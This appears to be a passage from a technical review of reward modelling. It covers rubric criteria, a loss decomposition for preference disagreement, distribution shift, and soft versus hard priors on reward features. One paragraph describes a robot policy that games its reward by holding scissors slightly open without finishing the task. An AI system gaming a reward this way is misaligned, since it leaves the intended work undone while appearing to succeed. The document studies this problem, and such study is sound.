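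Gupta and colleagues conclude that the criteria should adapt to the prompt. In their method, CARMO, a language model writes criteria for the prompt and then scores the response on them. They report a gain of 2.1% on RewardBench among generative reward models that had no task-specific training. But the theorem also applies to CARMO, because with a given language model and given instructions, the total score is a function of the prompt and response, so some reward is uncorrelated with it. The same is true of a linear head on a frozen hidden representation, which uses a few thousand features. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either design to a list of 14 named qualities. The paper offers only an informal conjecture for the advantage of adaptive criteria, and Gupta and colleagues say that they don't mean their theorems to refute the performance of fixed criteria in complex real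 settings.

A companion theorem in the same paper needs a further assumption about how relevant the criteria are. It states that a model with only relevant criteria always beats one with the same number of criteria, some of them irrelevant. But two independent criteria that each have a correlation of 0.1 with the true reward together explain 2% of its variance, while one criterion with a correlation of 0.9 explains 81%, even when paired with an irrelevant one.

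Freedom to write new criteria also helps only if the criteria are good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), collects evidence that they are often poor. In one study it cites, rubrics that a language model wrote without special guidance cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by an average of 27%.

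Chen and colleagues also claim more than the theorem proves when they write that, as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero. The theorem proves that there is a reward the rubric misses, but not how likely people are to have that reward. Calculating a probability would require an assumption about which rewards are common. If the true reward pointed in a random direction in a 10,000-dimensional space, 14 criteria would on average explain 0.14% of its variance and the pessimism would be justified, but human preferences are unlikely to be random in this sense.

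Some direct evidence suggests that they are not. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features of responses that predict people's choices. They report that a small number of readable features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six widely used datasets.

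This weakens the worst-case argument for familiar responses, but not necessarily for unfamiliar ones. One concept in the earlier version is that the response has several paragraphs with headers. This concept may predict choices well in a dataset where careful answers have headers and badly in one where they don't. A short list of concepts can therefore capture most of the predictable variation in a dataset even if some of them are shortcuts.

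### Expert criteria that missed the intended quality

Preferences can also be hard to capture with criteria that experts write for one task. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client. Practising lawyers then judged the responses in two ways, by scoring them against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task and by choosing the better of two.

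The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. They also took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, where the intended better response had a win rate of 0.669 under comparison and 0.542 under the rubric. Pooling about 50 judgements of each kind per task turned this modest difference in reliability into a large one.

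Part of the gap may come from the format of the task, since the lawyers saw two responses at once when comparing and one at a time when using the rubric. How the responses were made also matters. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that the prompts changed all aspects of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. Nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. The review also cites a test on US law exams in which a judge that used the rubric to compare answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately. *JudgmentBench* therefore shows that a detailed expert rubric can miss differences that experts notice, but not how often this happens or how much of it comes from missing criteria.

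### Disagreement that no single score can represent

A reward model that distinguishes every response from every other could still fail to express people's preferences, because a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates this problem from the loss of information in the features.

Let $\bar p$ be the probability that an annotator drawn from the whole group prefers one response to another. The reward model sees only the features of the two responses, so it must treat all pairs with the same features alike. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over such pairs. The excess loss is the Bradley–Terry loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows every $\bar p$, and Dong and colleagues prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

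$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards, and $D$ is the KL divergence, taken between two yes-or-no probabilities.

The first part, the embedding loss, is the information lost when different responses have the same features. The second, the agreement cost, is the distance between the averaged preferences and the probabilities the reward predicts. It includes disagreement that no reward could fit and any error from fitting the reward badly.

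Their example has three responses. Suppose a third of annotators rank them A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. To match the first two preferences, the reward would have to fall by log 2, or 0.69, from A to B and again from B to C. That puts A 1.39 above C, but the third preference requires C to be 0.69 above A. The best compromise gives all three the same reward and predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair. The loss per distinct pair is

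$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log\frac{1/3}{1/2} = 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose the reward model has a single feature that is the same for A and C. Response A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3, so the average for that kind of pair is 1/2. The average between A and C is also 1/2, because the model can't tell which is which. Equal rewards fit these averages perfectly, but the averages have lost the same 0.057 nats of information:

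| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C look the same | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| All three look different | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Better features change the explanation for the loss here but not its size. Reducing the loss would require replacing the single reward for everyone, for example with a separate reward for each group.

### Is an intermediate number of features best?

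Dong and colleagues go further and argue that both very small and very large sets of features can be suboptimal, because as features become finer, the embedding loss falls but the agreement cost can rise. In their experiments, the sum of the two was often lowest for sets of intermediate size. If this held generally, it would be a reason to restrict features even with unlimited data.

However, it can't hold for the best attainable loss under the conditions they describe. They assume nested features, so a larger set contains all the information in a smaller one. If the head can compute any function of the features, it can still produce every reward that was possible with fewer features. Adding features therefore can't raise the lowest possible loss on the whole population. If the agreement cost of the best reward rises, the embedding loss must fall by at least as much.

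Their theorem doesn't contradict this, because it only gives lower bounds on the two parts. Combining them gives a lower bound on the loss of the form $c - ke$, where $e$ is the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$, $c$ doesn't depend on the number of features, and $k$ is at least 22. As the features improve, $e$ falls and the bound rises. The bound is therefore less informative for coarse features, but their loss isn't necessarily lower.

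The theorem also limits how far apart two rewards can be, and the limit depends on the features. Two responses that each beat the other half the time must get equal rewards. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, while A against B and B against C are both even. If the features distinguish all three responses, A and B must get equal rewards, and so must B and C. All three rewards are then equal, and the loss is 0.123 nats per pair. If the features don't distinguish B from C, the limit loosens and the loss falls to 0.068. An ordinary head without the limit does better than both, reaching 0.049 with all three responses distinguishable.

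The experimental results need a different explanation, since Dong and colleagues don't mention imposing this limit on the rewards they fitted. Their data were synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because they calculated the loss on the full datasets, not on held-out comparisons.

One possible cause is incomplete training. The paper fits a single score to each group of indistinguishable responses by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.05 and steps that shrink over time. It reports neither the number of steps nor a check that the scores had stopped changing. If the loss is an average over pairs, dividing the responses into more groups gives each score a smaller gradient, so the same number of steps leaves the scores further from their best values. The shortfall then counts as agreement cost.

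For DPO, the cause is easier to identify. Dong and colleagues took the rewards from a fixed policy and averaged them within each group, without refitting the rewards as the features changed. Averaging can improve bad rewards. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the policy's reward for A is 3 higher than for B, which implies they prefer A 95% of the time. The loss is 0.58 nats. If A and B fall into the same group, averaging makes their rewards equal and cuts the loss to 0.02. The coarse features give a lower loss only because averaging removes the policy's overconfident reward differences.

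With a limited number of comparisons, an intermediate number of features can be best because of the trade-off in the length example. A feature is worth including when its contribution is large enough to estimate. This would be true even if annotators agreed completely.

### Restricted features under a distribution shift

The decomposition describes the loss on one distribution of responses, so it can't show which features generalise better to another. Coarse features can be especially unreliable on a new distribution, because the responses that share a feature value may differ from those in the original one.

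Suppose the reward model's only input is whether an answer cites a source. People prefer an answer with a real citation to one without any 85% of the time, but prefer an answer with an invented citation only 20% of the time. If 90% of the citations in the training data are real, answers with citations win 78.5% of these comparisons. If only 10% of a new policy's citations are real, they win 26.5%. The reward model still predicts 78.5%, even though people's preferences haven't changed and the feature is measured without error. A feature that separated real citations from invented ones would avoid the error, provided that the training data contained enough invented citations to learn from.

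Dong and colleagues also consider a distribution that changes during training. Each round reweights responses by an exponential in their reward, as under reinforcement learning, and the reward model is then refitted to the new responses. This differs from scoring new responses with an old reward model. Even with refitting, they show that the mean squared error from indistinct features rises if the pairs on which it is largest also tend to gain probability. In ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose.

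### Hard and soft restrictions

A developer who is unsure whether length matters doesn't have to choose between dropping it and leaving its weight free. Adding a penalty of $50w_l^2$ to the total training loss, where $w_l$ is the fitted weight on length, expresses a belief that the true weight is probably within about 0.1 of zero. Under the same approximations as before, the squared error on test pairs with independent quality and length is:

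| True weight on length | Comparisons | Length dropped | Length penalised | Length free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.480 | 0.314 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.476 | 0.017 | 0.004 |

When the belief is right, the penalty does better than either leaving the weight free or dropping length. When the true weight is 0.5, the penalty does much worse than a free weight with 1,000 comparisons, but most of the extra error disappears with 20,000, while the error from dropping length hardly changes. The soft biases that Wilson recommends have this advantage of being correctable with more data, although enough comparisons would also outweigh the penalty when the weight on length comes only from noise in the quality feature.

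Experiments on simulated robot hands directly compare hard and soft priors. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) have a language model write reward functions as code, with no human comparisons. The difficulty is choosing which quantities to reward. In one task, the robot has to open a pair of scissors. When it was rewarded for how open they were, it held them slightly open and collected reward without finishing the task.

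To guide the choice, the researchers build a graph of which quantities affect one another and which affect success. A general-purpose causal model first estimates a rough graph from policies trained with different reward weights. Detailed recordings of the robot's movements then refine it. If $M$ is the matrix of connection strengths being learned and $M_{\text{prior}}$ is the rough version, the refinement includes the penalty

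$$\gamma\,\big\| C \odot (M - M_{\text{prior}}) \big\|^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $C$ contains a confidence between 0 and 1 for each connection, based on the size of its estimated effect. The penalty for changing a connection with a confidence of 0.1 is a hundredth of the penalty for the same change at a confidence of 1. A connection with no estimated effect has zero confidence, so fitting the recordings can add it without penalty, whereas a rigid version of the prior can't add it.

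This mattered in a ball-catching task, where the rough graph wrongly included the ball's velocity and missed a penalty for hard impacts. The soft version corrected both errors. Yang and colleagues learned the graph from 14 tasks and tested the resulting rewards on six others:

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Soft prior | 0.85 |
| Rigid prior | 0.38 |
| No prior | 0.36 |
| Same connections at every moment of a task | 0.35 |
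| Graph guessed by a language model | 0.09 |

The rigid prior gave almost no improvement over no prior, so the benefit of the rough graph depended on letting the data correct it. But removing the part of the method that lets connections vary from moment to moment hurt performance just as much, so this correction was only one of several things the system needed. The experiments also measured the success rates of robot policies on six related tasks, not the accuracy of reward models on human preferences.

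The final step of the method is a hard restriction, in which the language model must give zero weight to every quantity with no path to success in the completed graph. The soft prior applies only while the system is learning which quantities matter. The last row of the table suggests that the rewards depend heavily on identifying those quantities correctly. In that test, the language model generated the graph from a description of the task and the available measurements, without any of the recorded data, and the same hard step followed. The graph seemed plausible, but the resulting rewards did much worse than those from a graph learned with no prior.
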